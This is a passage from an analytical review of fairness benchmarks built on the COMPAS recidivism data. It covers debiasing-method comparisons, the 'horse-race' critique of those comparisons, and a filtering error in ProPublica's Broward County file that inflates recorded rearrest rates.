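With 101 models, the value is 1 if they all agree, 0.70 if they split 83 to 18, and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50, which is no better than choosing the label by coin toss.

On the COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended on which records happened to be in the training data. Low self-consistency was about equally common in both racial groups, so no measure of the gap between groups would have revealed it.

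Retraining also changed the gap. Averaged over many logistic regression models, the false positive rate was 14.7 per cent for non-white defendants and 12.6 per cent for white defendants, a difference of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Cooper and colleagues found similarly small gaps on most of the benchmarks they tried, including mortgage datasets with hundreds of thousands of records. They concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair before any debiasing, and that researchers who report large gaps have often examined too few models. If the gap is within the variation between retrained models, a ranking of methods for removing it means very little.

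This does not refute ProPublica's finding. COMPAS had already scored the defendants, so retraining cannot explain the 21-point gap in its false positive rates (the margin of sampling error is about 3 points on the full file). Cooper and colleagues trained new models and compared white defendants with everyone else, grouping Hispanic and Asian defendants with black defendants. Their result is about the benchmark, and even there, comparing only black and white defendants might show a larger gap.

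They propose having many models vote and declining to predict when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. This usually made the remaining predictions more accurate, partly because it left out the hardest cases. With random forests and a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, it would leave almost half of the COMPAS test cases without a prediction. Averaging groups of models before the vote leaves fewer cases without a prediction but produces more errors.

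### Comparing methods on equal terms

Post-processing, which dates from 2016, sets a separate threshold for each group so that the error rates match. Hundreds of later papers have reported improvements on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two mistakes have distorted these comparisons.

One mistake is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Suppose that a new method leaves a gap of 5 points between groups and is 80 per cent accurate, while post-processing with no gap is 78 per cent accurate. Post-processing might also reach 80 per cent or more if it were allowed a gap of 5 points, so these figures don't show that the new method is better. Most software for post-processing could only aim for exact equality, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a version that accepts any limit r. It requires that no two groups differ by more than r in either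 their true positive rates or their false positive rates.

The other mistake is to give the methods different starting points. A new method built on a strong model may beat post-processing applied to a weak one, even if it is no better at reducing gaps. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt reverse the effect of each method in a step they call unprocessing. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train many models, with and without debiasing, and keep the risk scores behind each model's predictions.
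2. Unprocess every model by choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Pick the model that is most accurate after this step.
4. Choose new group thresholds for that one model that give the highest accuracy within a limit r, and repeat for a range of limits.
5. Compare the results on unseen data with all the original models.

They trained about 11,000 models in 11 test settings. Most of the data came from a large US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment or health insurance coverage. In every setting, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within the margin of error. On three of the five main datasets, that model came from a debiasing method. In those cases the method had helped by producing better risk estimates, and setting a separate threshold for each group could then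 reduce the gap.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that post-processing is close to the best way of equalizing error rates if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of risk. Modern methods probably produce such scores on tables of survey data, but they may not on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. The difficulty of equalizing error rates also depends on how the groups are defined. On the income data, the most accurate model had an error-rate gap of 0.38 with four racial groups, but 0.16 when only black and white people were included.

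The result covers only error-rate balance, and Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates. They left out COMPAS because of known problems with the data. Their winning method requires each person's group when it makes a decision, and using race this way could be unlawful in an American court.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons cover many more datasets, and most still find that no method is consistently best. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets. They combined these with different choices of group, such as race, sex or both, to produce 136 scenarios. In each scenario they ran seven debiasing methods and an ordinary logistic regression, using five random seeds and splits, for 5,440 models in total.

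Many of the methods' effects were 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. When a method reduced a gap, accuracy often fell. Three methods tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios and none consistently beat the rest. One of the three, learned fair representations, re-encodes the data to hide group membership while keeping information that helps prediction. It sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

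Learned fair representations also did poorly in Cruz and Hardt's tests, where the method achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because a method can lose a lot of accuracy and still rank high on fairness. Simson and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal gaps or correct for differences between the underlying models, so it is unclear how much of the instability would remain if they had.

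Simson and colleagues trained simple models to predict, from a description of the dataset, how well each debiasing method would work. These models explained a substantial part of the variation in the results. How easily the other columns revealed a person's group mattered for every method. Differences in base rates were important for some methods and negligible for others. The team presents its experiments as illustrations of how the collection can be used, not as a definitive benchmark.

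Results are similar for data other than tables of personal records. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found no method that did best on all seven of its main datasets, and a carefully tuned ordinary model often did as well as the specialised methods. A broad enough comparison can still produce a clear order. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, conventional debiasing methods beat those based on large language models.

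Simulations can show why a ranking changes, because the researcher knows exactly what is wrong with the data. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bank that lends to 20,000 applicants in stages and learns only whether the loans it granted were repaid. The paper compared five lending policies, none of which includes an explicit fairness rule. Three approve some applicants whose repayment is uncertain, to learn more about them. Another, the counterfactual policy, also takes account of whether rejected applicants would probably have repaid.

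The best policy depended on the kind of bias in the data. The counterfactual policy ranked well on fairness when past disadvantage or faulty recording biased the repayment outcomes. It ranked worst when the records misstated applicants' incomes, because the error carried over into its estimates. The ranking could also differ between the two kinds of outcome bias. The plain policy with no exploration had the smallest gap in accuracy when past disadvantage had lowered one group's true repayment rate, but the counterfactual policy brought the gap close to zero when the bank had merely recorded that group's repayments wrongly.

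Lee and colleagues say they designed the simulations to illustrate mechanisms, not to benchmark methods for use. They write in the main text that the counterfactual policy improves fairness with little or no loss of profit, which is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where it is consistently the least profitable of the five policies. But the dependence on the type of bias is a serious problem for rankings on real data, because researchers usually cannot tell which of these biases their data contain.

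### When one method helps and when it does harm

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) examines when a single debiasing method works, rather than ranking several. It tests the post-processing tool in the software package Fairlearn in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education among other fields. The main measure is the demographic parity gap, the largest difference between any two groups in the share with a positive prediction. When each type of model is counted separately, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases with an initial gap above 0.2 and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases with an initial gap below 0.05.

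Several of the failures came from the way the study measured the gap. In the COMPAS evaluation, the tool seemed to make two of the three models worse. But the test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these two groups set the size of the gap. The reported gaps after post-processing were 0.714, 0.714 and 0.571, which are five, five and four sevenths. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the tool reduced the gap for all three models:

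| Model trained on COMPAS data | All groups, before → after | Groups of 30 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |

Applying this minimum throughout raises the count from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The last exception was a random forest that predicted students' results. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the model's training records, which the model fitted almost perfectly. With those thresholds the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363, but when Narla chose them on held-out records, it fell to 0.007. The other two types of model improved less with held-out records than with training records.

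The evidence of harm where gaps were already small is weaker. The four cases come from only two lending datasets, and the gap stayed below 0.05 in all of them. One gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019, and another started at 0.005, so it had almost no room to fall. The agricultural loans offer a more convincing example. When the tool was set to equalize error rates there, one model's gap in those rates rose from 0.073 to 0.177.

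The 14 cases are also not all independent. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records, and counting only one of these evaluations changes the original result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which is kept. The two evaluations differ only in how they prepare and model the data, but this changed the gap after post-processing from 0.030 to 0.014 for the same type of model.

A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment. In one dataset of consumer loans, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter. Post-processing brought the ratio close to 1, but only by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, when the actual default rate was 20 per cent. Some of this change may be due to the post-processing tool's accuracy target, which differed from the original model's, rather than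 to the fairness constraint.

### How much a ranking can tell a user

One reading of these experiments is that rankings are too unstable to be useful. The best method on one dataset may do worse than others on the next, many differences between methods are too small to matter, and on COMPAS data even an individual's prediction can change with the training sample. A designer who picks the top method from a published comparison has little reason to expect it to do best on their own data.

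The evidence better fits the other reading, that rankings are informative once researchers match the conditions and state them. Part of the instability is noise, which researchers can reduce with repeated splits, larger test sets and a minimum group size, as Narla's corrected COMPAS figures show. Another part comes from unfair comparisons, and once Cruz and Hardt removed these, they got the same answer in all 11 settings. The rest reflects real differences between datasets, which Simson and colleagues could partly predict.

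But matching the conditions also means that a ranking applies to fewer cases. Cruz and Hardt's result applies to someone who wants equal error rates, has tabular data with good risk estimates, and is allowed to use a separate threshold for each group. It doesn't help someone who wants equally reliable labels or isn't allowed to take race into account. An agency would therefore learn the most by comparing methods on its own records, with the fairness measure and the permitted gap fixed in advance.

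Even a local and perfectly repeatable test can mislead. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines debiasing methods in a college's early-warning system for students. It reports that one method, run with 20 different random seeds, changed 706 predictions every time when correcting for residency and none when correcting for gender. The results were stable because the method always treats the group with the fewest records as the disadvantaged one, whether or not that group is worse off.

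### What the experiments leave open about courts

In none of these experiments did researchers observe a judge. Those who used Broward's records trained their own models on them, and a method that reduces a gap in such a model might not do so in COMPAS. Most of the other datasets concern income, credit or education, so a method's success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on criminal records.

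Like the proofs, most of the experiments treat the recorded outcomes as the true ones. Lee and colleagues could check their policies against actual repayment because they had invented the applicants, but a researcher with arrest records cannot check who actually committed a crime.

A benchmark also treats each high-risk label as a decision. In court, a judge may ignore the label, or follow it for some defendants and not others, so halving the gap in labels might not halve the gap in detention. Accuracy scores also give every error the same weight. In the example of groups A and B, the adjusted rule spares 99 people a mistaken high-risk label but gives a low-risk label to 99 people who are later rearrested. Accuracy stays the same, but a court would need to know how long the first 99 would have spent in jail and what the others were arrested for.

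## The 'horse-race' critique and the replies to it

Experiments that rank debiasing methods treat recorded outcomes as true and leave out the judge's role. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argued that for these and other reasons COMPAS records are a poor general test of fairness algorithms.

The eight authors came from several fields. Samantha Zottola and Sarah Desmarais, of the firm Policy Research Associates, had reviewed the evidence on how well pretrial risk tools predict. Aaron Horowitz worked for the American Civil Liberties Union and Kristian Lum for Twitter. Michelle Bao was at Stanford, Angela Zhou at Berkeley, Brian Brubach at Wellesley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian at Brown. Venkatasubramanian had also worked on Friedler and colleagues' 2018 comparison of debiasing methods, so at least one of the critics had done this kind of work. Bao and colleagues presented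 the paper in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Bao and colleagues use the phrase "horse-race" only once, in their closing recommendations. They use it for comparisons that run several methods on the same records and rank the methods by score, without asking what the records mean in their own field. They call this misleading and add that readers could mistake the result for a finding about criminal justice. Their criticism is aimed at papers that propose a new method and use the data to show how well it performs. They exempt research that uses standard methods to learn about the records themselves, such as Flores and colleagues' re-analysis of the Broward scores.

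### The premises

A fairness experiment needs each person's outcome, group, and other facts such as age and criminal history. Bao and colleagues argue that criminal justice records contain errors in all three, and that the errors are often related to race. Arrest is used as a proxy for offending, which nobody observes directly, and a missed court date as a proxy for flight, although people often miss court because of work or transport. In one study, officers' entries for race were inconsistent for everyone except people they had recorded as black. Past arrests partly reflect where police patrol. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who says that three past arrests suggested that a white man was really bad news, but only that a black man had been living in the city.

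Earlier decisions also determine who is in the data. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have been rearrested if released, so the outcomes cover only people who were free. If judges release black and white defendants by different standards, the released defendants are not comparable samples of the two groups. The usual statistical corrections assume that the records contain everything that influenced the judge, but a judge may also have responded to something unrecorded, such as relatives in the courtroom. A successful reform changes who is arrested and detained, so older records may no longer describe the people a court sees.

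A fair score does not guarantee a fair decision, because judges can ignore the score and local officials decide what it triggers. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, should never be used to recommend detention, according to its guidance. Yet when Cook County, Illinois, adopted the tool in 2015, the county recommended detention for people with the highest scores. "High risk" also means different things in different tools. In one study that Bao and colleagues cite, the predicted chance of a new arrest for people with that label ranged from 10 to 42 per cent.

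Researchers who reuse a prediction task also take on its value judgements. Choosing a tool for its ability to reduce crime favours jailing people over rehabilitating them, because people in jail can commit few crimes outside it. Someone also had to decide whether to count convictions for conduct that is now legal, and whether an old missed court date should ever stop counting. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) computes a "fair risk score" from inputs it treats as relatively fair. For COMPAS it uses the number of prior offences, which Bao and colleagues regard as tainted by policing. This choice looks technical and may be defensible, but it makes a contested claim about justice.

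Finally, publishing habits encourage researchers to reuse datasets. Conference reviewers expect a comparison with earlier methods on familiar data, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response. That favours free datasets with demographic labels, because getting access to new criminal justice records can take months. Bao and colleagues call leaving out the usual dataset "a dangerous gamble". Reuse also has the legitimate purpose of making results comparable. Chen and colleagues, for instance, reused 44 tasks from an earlier study, including those based on COMPAS.

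### Two conclusions that need different support

Bao and colleagues draw two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that horse races on these data are poor evidence about algorithms, and the second is that they provide no evidence about criminal justice.

The conclusion about criminal justice would hold even if the records were perfect. A ranking of labels would still not show what judges do with them, and a court that wants to rehabilitate people may have little use for the method that best predicts arrests. The conclusion about algorithms depends on errors in the data and on who is missing from it. Publishing habits explain how a bad benchmark could survive, but they don't support either conclusion, because a popular dataset can also be a good one.

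Errors might affect every method equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Bao and colleagues argue that measured performance is biased, but they do not demonstrate a case in which the ranking changes, although such a case is easy to construct.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in group A but 250 in group B. Two tools each label 60 per cent of reoffenders high risk, whether or not the police catch them. Tool 1 also labels 20 per cent of non-reoffenders high risk in both groups. Tool 2 labels 20 per cent of non-reoffenders high risk in group A but 10 per cent in group B.

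| | Tool 1, A | Tool 1, B | Tool 2, A | Tool 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 / 500 = 20% | 100 / 500 = 20% | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| Reoffended without an arrest, labelled high risk | 60 / 100 | 150 / 250 | 60 / 100 | 150 / 250 |
| False positive rate in the records | 160 / 600 = 27% | 250 / 750 = 33% | 160 / 600 = 27% | 200 / 750 = 27% |

The recorded false negative rate is 40 per cent throughout. In the records, Tool 2 has equal error rates and Tool 1 has a gap of 7 points. A horse race based on the records would therefore pick Tool 2, even though in reality Tool 1 treats the groups alike and Tool 2 wrongly flags people in the more heavily policed group twice as often.

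### When "high risk" becomes the good outcome

Datasets usually code a yes-or-no outcome as 1 or 0, and programmers call 1 the positive label. In ProPublica's file, 1 means a new arrest. Bao and colleagues describe experiments that treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, simply because it is the "positive" one. One of the eight co-authors had seen this several times when reviewing papers for leading conferences.

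The mistake changes which error a method corrects. Equal opportunity, a relaxed form of error-rate balance, requires that people who qualify for the favourable label receive it equally often in each group. For defendants, the favourable label is low risk, and those with no new arrest qualify for it. The measure should therefore equalize false positive rates. With the coding reversed, it equalizes the share of rearrested people labelled high risk, and therefore false negative rates. A method could satisfy the reversed measure perfectly without narrowing the gap in false positive rates, which was the centre of ProPublica's complaint.

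The reversal also changes which group seems disadvantaged. In Broward, COMPAS labelled 59 per cent of black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants as high risk. A researcher who mistook that label for a benefit would conclude that the tool favoured black defendants.

The paper's other example is a 2017 study that treats "granted bail" as the positive decision. Many defendants cannot afford bail and stay in jail, so the study counts some jailed defendants as having received the favourable outcome.

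### How often researchers use COMPAS

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles on fairness from seven conferences and more than twenty workshops held between 2014 and June 2021. They documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared in only one article. Three datasets were used most often: Adult, drawn from a 1994 US census survey; COMPAS; and German Credit, the records of people who received loans from a German bank between 1973 and 1975.

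Two later surveys allow a rough comparison. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, counted each use of a dataset in an article and added a smaller count for 2023. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed software engineering studies and updated their search in September 2025.

| Survey | What it counted | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
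|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabris and colleagues | 558 articles, 2014 to mid-2021 | 118 | 81 | 35 |
| Simson and colleagues, main survey | 280 uses of tabular datasets, to 2021 | 84 | 69 | 26 |
| Simson and colleagues, later count | 64 uses at two conferences in 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | 95 software-fairness studies, to September 2025 | 48 | 30 | 37 |

The share of uses that involved COMPAS fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent between the two counts by Simson and colleagues. The decline may be real, since Folktables, a new set of census data, had become the second most used dataset by the later count. But that count covers only two conferences and a wider range of tasks. In software engineering, almost a third of the studies used COMPAS, though that total includes work from before the critique.

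The practice continued through 2026. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a new debiasing method on COMPAS with groups defined by gender and age, leaving out the racial comparison that made the data famous. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the COMPAS records to test whether an audit designed for hiring software works elsewhere. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* includes COMPAS among three "well-established benchmarks".

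Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of the three datasets to early, influential work that used them, which gave later researchers an incentive to do the same. They see merits in the data. The records come from real human processes, identify people's groups and have different base rates, and using a standard dataset suggests that nobody invented the data to suit the method. COMPAS also has a more realistic task than Adult, which asks whether someone earns more than $50,000. But they advise scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world that rests on these datasets.

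### What researchers do to the data

The main argument for a shared dataset is that it makes results comparable, and Simson and colleagues' survey undermines that argument. Of the 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race. Those 59 papers used eight different approaches. Thirty-eight dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. In 53 papers, only two groups remained.

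A handful of people can determine the measured gap in a very small group, as in Narla's experiment, so there is a statistical reason to leave such groups out. But few authors explained their choice, and a reader who sees only the name "COMPAS" cannot tell which people a result covers. Across all datasets in the survey, readers would have to guess the model's inputs, or could not work them out at all, in half of the 262 prediction experiments. Only 39 per cent of the 280 uses came with analysis code.

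To see how much such choices matter, Simson and colleagues used records of a Portuguese bank's telephone sales, which nine articles had prepared in seven different ways. The articles used different versions of the file and different age bands, and some measured fairness by age while others used job or marital status. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on the data prepared in each way and ranked them. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship, was 0.75 for predictive performance and 0.04 for fairness. The second-fairest model under one preparation was the second least fair under another. Rankings of the debiasing methods from Friedler and colleagues' comparison were also unstable.

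Some of that disagreement has causes other than careless preparation. The fairest model by age need not be the fairest by marital status. Also, the measure that Simson and colleagues call the equalized odds difference compares only true positive rates, according to the formula in their appendix. These rates depend only on the customers who accepted the bank's offer, so they vary more by chance than rates based on everyone. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses the whole test set, were more stable. The experiment still shows that two papers can name the same dataset and fairness measure but recommend different models, both with good reason.

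*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its five benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, need no additional cleaning, but Fabris and colleagues list missing values, redundant columns and faulty outcomes in the COMPAS files. The 2025 paper used IBM's AI Fairness 360 software, which already drops incomplete rows, and this may be why it describes further cleaning as unnecessary. However, dropping rows cannot correct outcomes that ProPublica recorded wrongly.

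### Keeping COMPAS for comparison

Some researchers accept the critique and use the dataset anyway. Zehlike and colleagues, whose method blends calibration with balance in each class of outcome, list and acknowledge Bao and colleagues' objections, then present their COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues. In *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) train a model to be accurate overall and about equally accurate in every group. They mention the heavy criticism of COMPAS and say they use it "only to support comparison against previous works".

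Authors who make such a disclaimer accept the critique as it applies to criminal justice, and that is enough if they keep to it. Zehlike and colleagues do not keep to it entirely, because they conclude from the same records that COMPAS, a tool that courts use, treats women too harshly and men too gently. They also read a score of 5 as a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, and fault COMPAS because its predictions are less than 90 per cent accurate at scores of 1 and 10. But the scores are ranks, so a score of 1 is not a forecast of a 10 per cent risk. This is the loss of context that Bao and colleagues describe, and it occurs in a paper that endorses their critique.

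The disclaimer does not answer the complaint about evidence on algorithms, because comparing a new method with older ones on COMPAS records is a horse race, whatever it is called. Papers can also use the results to support broader claims. Sahyouni and colleagues report in their abstract improvements of up to 22.5 per cent in demographic parity over the best competing methods. Their improvement on Adult, the only other dataset they used, was 18.6 per cent, so the higher figure appears to come from COMPAS. The abstract includes no warning to discount it.

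Comparison with earlier work is also a weaker reason to use COMPAS than it seems. Researchers prepare the COMPAS files in so many ways that they cannot directly compare a new result with a published one. Sahyouni and colleagues sensibly reran the competing methods under their own procedure, but anyone who does that could use another dataset. Zehlike and colleagues have even less need of COMPAS, because Kleinberg and colleagues' result is a theorem about any data, not a set of COMPAS results to match. Each paper that keeps the dataset for comparison also gives later researchers another reason to use it.

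### What a flawed dataset can still test

A stronger defence is that some questions about an algorithm have the same answer whatever the records mean. Researchers can use any fixed dataset to check whether training settles on a stable solution, how long it takes, and whether a limit on the gap between groups still holds for people the model has not seen. In the example above, Tool 2 does equalize the error rates in the records, so the test is enough for someone who only wants to know whether its software works.

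Elzayn and Goldin used COMPAS to check that their equation for total unfairness holds in samples of realistic size. Errors in the arrest records could not affect that check, because the equation applies to whatever yes-or-no outcomes the dataset contains.

This defence rules out the most sweeping version of the critique, that experiments on COMPAS are worthless, but it doesn't justify the usual ranking. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a method always works, but a win on one dataset is weak evidence that the method will win on another. Similarly, running the hiring audit on COMPAS shows that the software can process records from another field, but not that its explanations of bias would be correct there.

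Whether a dataset's faults matter depends on what it is used for. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) needed a dataset for checking how well the recorded facts about people match their own descriptions of themselves. It used Fabris and colleagues' documentation to choose German Credit over COMPAS and Adult, because German Credit has a single real-world task and a manageable number of clearly coded features. The paper acknowledges that the data are old and include too many bad loans, but judges that this matters less for its purpose than it would for credit scoring. Few papers that use COMPAS as a benchmark explain their choice this carefully.

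### What the critics propose instead

Bao and colleagues say that reviewers should encourage well-designed simulations when researchers use COMPAS only because they think reviewers expect real records. They do not ask researchers to abandon criminal justice data. The designer of a simulation knows the true values. Alongside their COMPAS test, Zehlike and colleagues invented 100,000 loan applicants, each with a true score and a distorted prediction, and could see exactly how far the predictions overrated one group and underrated the other. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) generated 30 artificial datasets for each setting it tested, which helps to separate the effect of the setting from chance.

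Researchers who design both a method and the simulated data used to test it may create data that favor the method. Zehlike and colleagues also considered simulating missing outcomes but decided against it, because decisions can leave outcomes unobserved in endless ways and they saw no basis for choosing which ones to simulate.

As one remedy, Bao and colleagues want researchers to state a method's assumptions and test whether it still works when those assumptions are slightly wrong. In the example of the two tools, a ranking based on arrests assumes that police catch reoffenders equally often in both groups. Suppose police catch 80 per cent of reoffenders in group A. Tool 1 then has the smaller recorded gap if they catch more than 65 per cent in group B, and Tool 2 does if they catch less. Researchers usually cannot know the true rate, but they can report the rate at which their ranking would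 change.

Bao and colleagues also call for closer study of the usual performance measures. A score with equal AUCs, for example, ranks people equally well within each group but may rank them poorly across groups. Black defendants who were not rearrested could still often score above white defendants who were.

Another proposal is to document datasets better. Bao and colleagues recommend datasheets, which record how a dataset was created and what its limits are, and Fabris and colleagues wrote one for each of the three dominant datasets. The history of German Credit suggests that datasheets help only if people read them. That dataset uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, divorced or separated, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex. A correction appeared in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found that researchers were still comparing men and women in the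 data years later.

Working with criminologists and psychologists would address more of the problem but take more time and work. These researchers can spend years building the relationships that give them access to records, and then have to link files from several agencies. They also have standards that fairness experiments often lack. Psychologists usually test a tool across its full range of scores rather than at a single threshold, and a published checklist lists 50 items that a risk assessment study should report. Bao and colleagues admit that such collaborations fit badly with the pace of computer science conferences.

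They also doubt whether a sound benchmark for a system like criminal justice can exist "in a beneficial and ethical way", but they leave this as a question for future work and do not argue that it is impossible. Their own premises suggest that a benchmark of fair decisions could not be sound. Nobody has a complete record of offences or knows what detained people would have done if released, and the same score can lead to different decisions in different courts. A benchmark that only tests whether a method closes a gap in recorded outcomes needs none of this information. It could be sound for that purpose, but a court would still have to find out whether the winning method improved its decisions.

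## How the Broward County data were assembled, and their errors

ProPublica built the Broward County file from several agencies' records. One of its filters kept almost a thousand people whom it should have dropped, all of them with a new arrest. ProPublica therefore didn't treat recorded outcomes consistently, which is a problem even for a benchmark that only tests whether a method closes a gap in those outcomes.

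### From agency records to one table

The reporters combined the COMPAS scores and court records with the sheriff's jail records from January 2013 to April 2016 and prison records from the website of Florida's corrections department. ProPublica could not always tell which case had led to a score, so it looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment.

The economist Matias Barenstein retraced the filters in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*.

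| Filter | People left |
|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 |
| Assessed before trial | 11,757 |
| Without the last 756 ID numbers | 11,001 |
| Without people for whom ProPublica found no case | 10,331 |
| New arrest within two years, or two years outside jail and prison | 7,214 |
| Arrest within 30 days of the score | 6,172 |

Barenstein could find no reason for dropping the people with the last 756 ID numbers. The ID numbers do not follow date order, and many of these people had enough follow-up to stay in the data.

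ProPublica used the file of 7,214 people for its tables of error rates and the file of 6,172 for its regressions, which needed details of the original charge. Responsibly's code repeats the filters for the smaller file. Besides applying the 30-day rule, it removes people with no case or no score, and ordinary traffic offences. Earlier filters had already removed the people with no case or score, and only two people had traffic charges, so the 30-day rule must account for at least 1,040 of the 1,042 rows removed. The rule does not make the outcomes more reliable. In the smaller file, 45.5 per cent of people were arrested again within two years, compared with 45.1 per cent in the larger one.

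The smaller of ProPublica's files on violent crime leaves out everyone whose new arrest was for a non-violent offence, who should instead count as having no violent arrest. Of the 6,454 people behind ProPublica's table for the violence score, 11 per cent had a new violent arrest, compared with 16 per cent of the 4,020 people in its regression, which used the smaller file. Friedler and colleagues' comparison of debiasing methods used 4,010 people for violent rearrest, which suggests that it started from the same file.

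### The missing cut-off

The main error comes from the filter that produced the 7,214 rows.

1. The court records end on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up.
2. ProPublica kept anyone who had a new arrest within two years, and anyone who had spent two years outside jail and prison.
3. Suppose COMPAS scored two people on 1 October 2014, 18 months before the records end. One has a new arrest in 2015 and stays in the file. The other has none and drops out, because two years have not passed.
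4. As a result, everyone in the file with a score from after 1 April 2014 has a new arrest. There are 998 of them.
5. Without those 998, the file has 6,216 people, of whom 2,253 had a new arrest within two years. The rearrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

The error is obvious when the data are split by scoring date. Of the people scored in each quarter up to March 2014, 35 to 38 per cent were arrested again. In each of the next three quarters, 99 or 100 per cent were.

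The faulty rule was public: Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial that follows ProPublica's analysis, lists it among the reasons for removing rows. Northpointe analysed the file in 2016, as did Flores and colleagues, and neither noticed the problem. Bao and colleagues mention it but describe it as a longer timeframe for people with a new arrest, which is easy to misread as longer follow-up. The assessment dates for that group covered a longer range, but the 998 extra people had less than two years of follow-up.

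A survival curve avoids the problem because it counts each person only for as long as the records cover them. For all 10,331 people, it gives a two-year rearrest rate of 34 per cent. ProPublica's Cox model also counts people this way, so the error does not affect it.

The corrected rate of 36 per cent is probably still a little high. Barenstein attributes the gap between it and 34 per cent to the different mix of people. But the filter also dropped people with no new arrest who had spent part of the two years in custody. They made up roughly a tenth of the people with no new arrest, even among those scored in 2013. Putting them back would lower the rate to about 34 per cent.

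Anyone can fix the main error by deleting the records of people scored after 1 April 2014. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* lists the dataset as no longer maintained, so ProPublica's download will not change.

### What the correction changes

These rates use Barenstein's counts, with a threshold of 5.

| | Black defendants, before → after | White defendants, before → after |
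|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 30.2% |
| Share labelled high risk | 58.8% → 56.5% | 34.8% → 31.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% → 44.8% | 23.5% → 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% → 27.9% | 47.7% → 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% → 54.6% | 59.1% → 48.6% |
| Low-risk labels that proved wrong | 35.0% → 27.5% | 28.8% → 21.6% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate stays the same because the correction removes only people with a new arrest. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 people removed had similar scores to the others with a new arrest. About 62 per cent of those removed had a medium or high score, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

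Northpointe's defence looks slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from four points to six, and just over half of the high-risk labels given to white defendants now turn out to be wrong.

The correction also undermines ProPublica's argument that COMPAS underpredicted for white defendants, but not its argument that COMPAS overpredicted for black defendants. In the corrected data, the share with a high-risk label exceeds the rearrest rate in both groups, by 14 percentage points for black defendants and 2 points for white defendants.

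The difference in base rates stays at 12 to 13 points, so the impossibility theorems apply as before.

### Follow-up, custody, race and age

Bao and colleagues object that two years is the wrong period for a pretrial tool, which should predict only what happens before the case closes, since a later arrest would lead to a new assessment. But Northpointe's guide gives two years as the period for this score, so the mismatch is between the score and Broward's use of it for pretrial decisions. Each defendant also had a score for the risk of missing court, which is closer to what a pretrial judge needs to know, but ProPublica did not analyse it.

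The file treats time in custody inconsistently. People with no new arrest stayed in the file only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison. But according to Criminal Justice Datasheets, the two-year period in which a new arrest counts starts on the day of the assessment, even for someone in custody who has little opportunity to reoffend. Fabris and colleagues add that no field clearly shows whether a defendant was released before trial.

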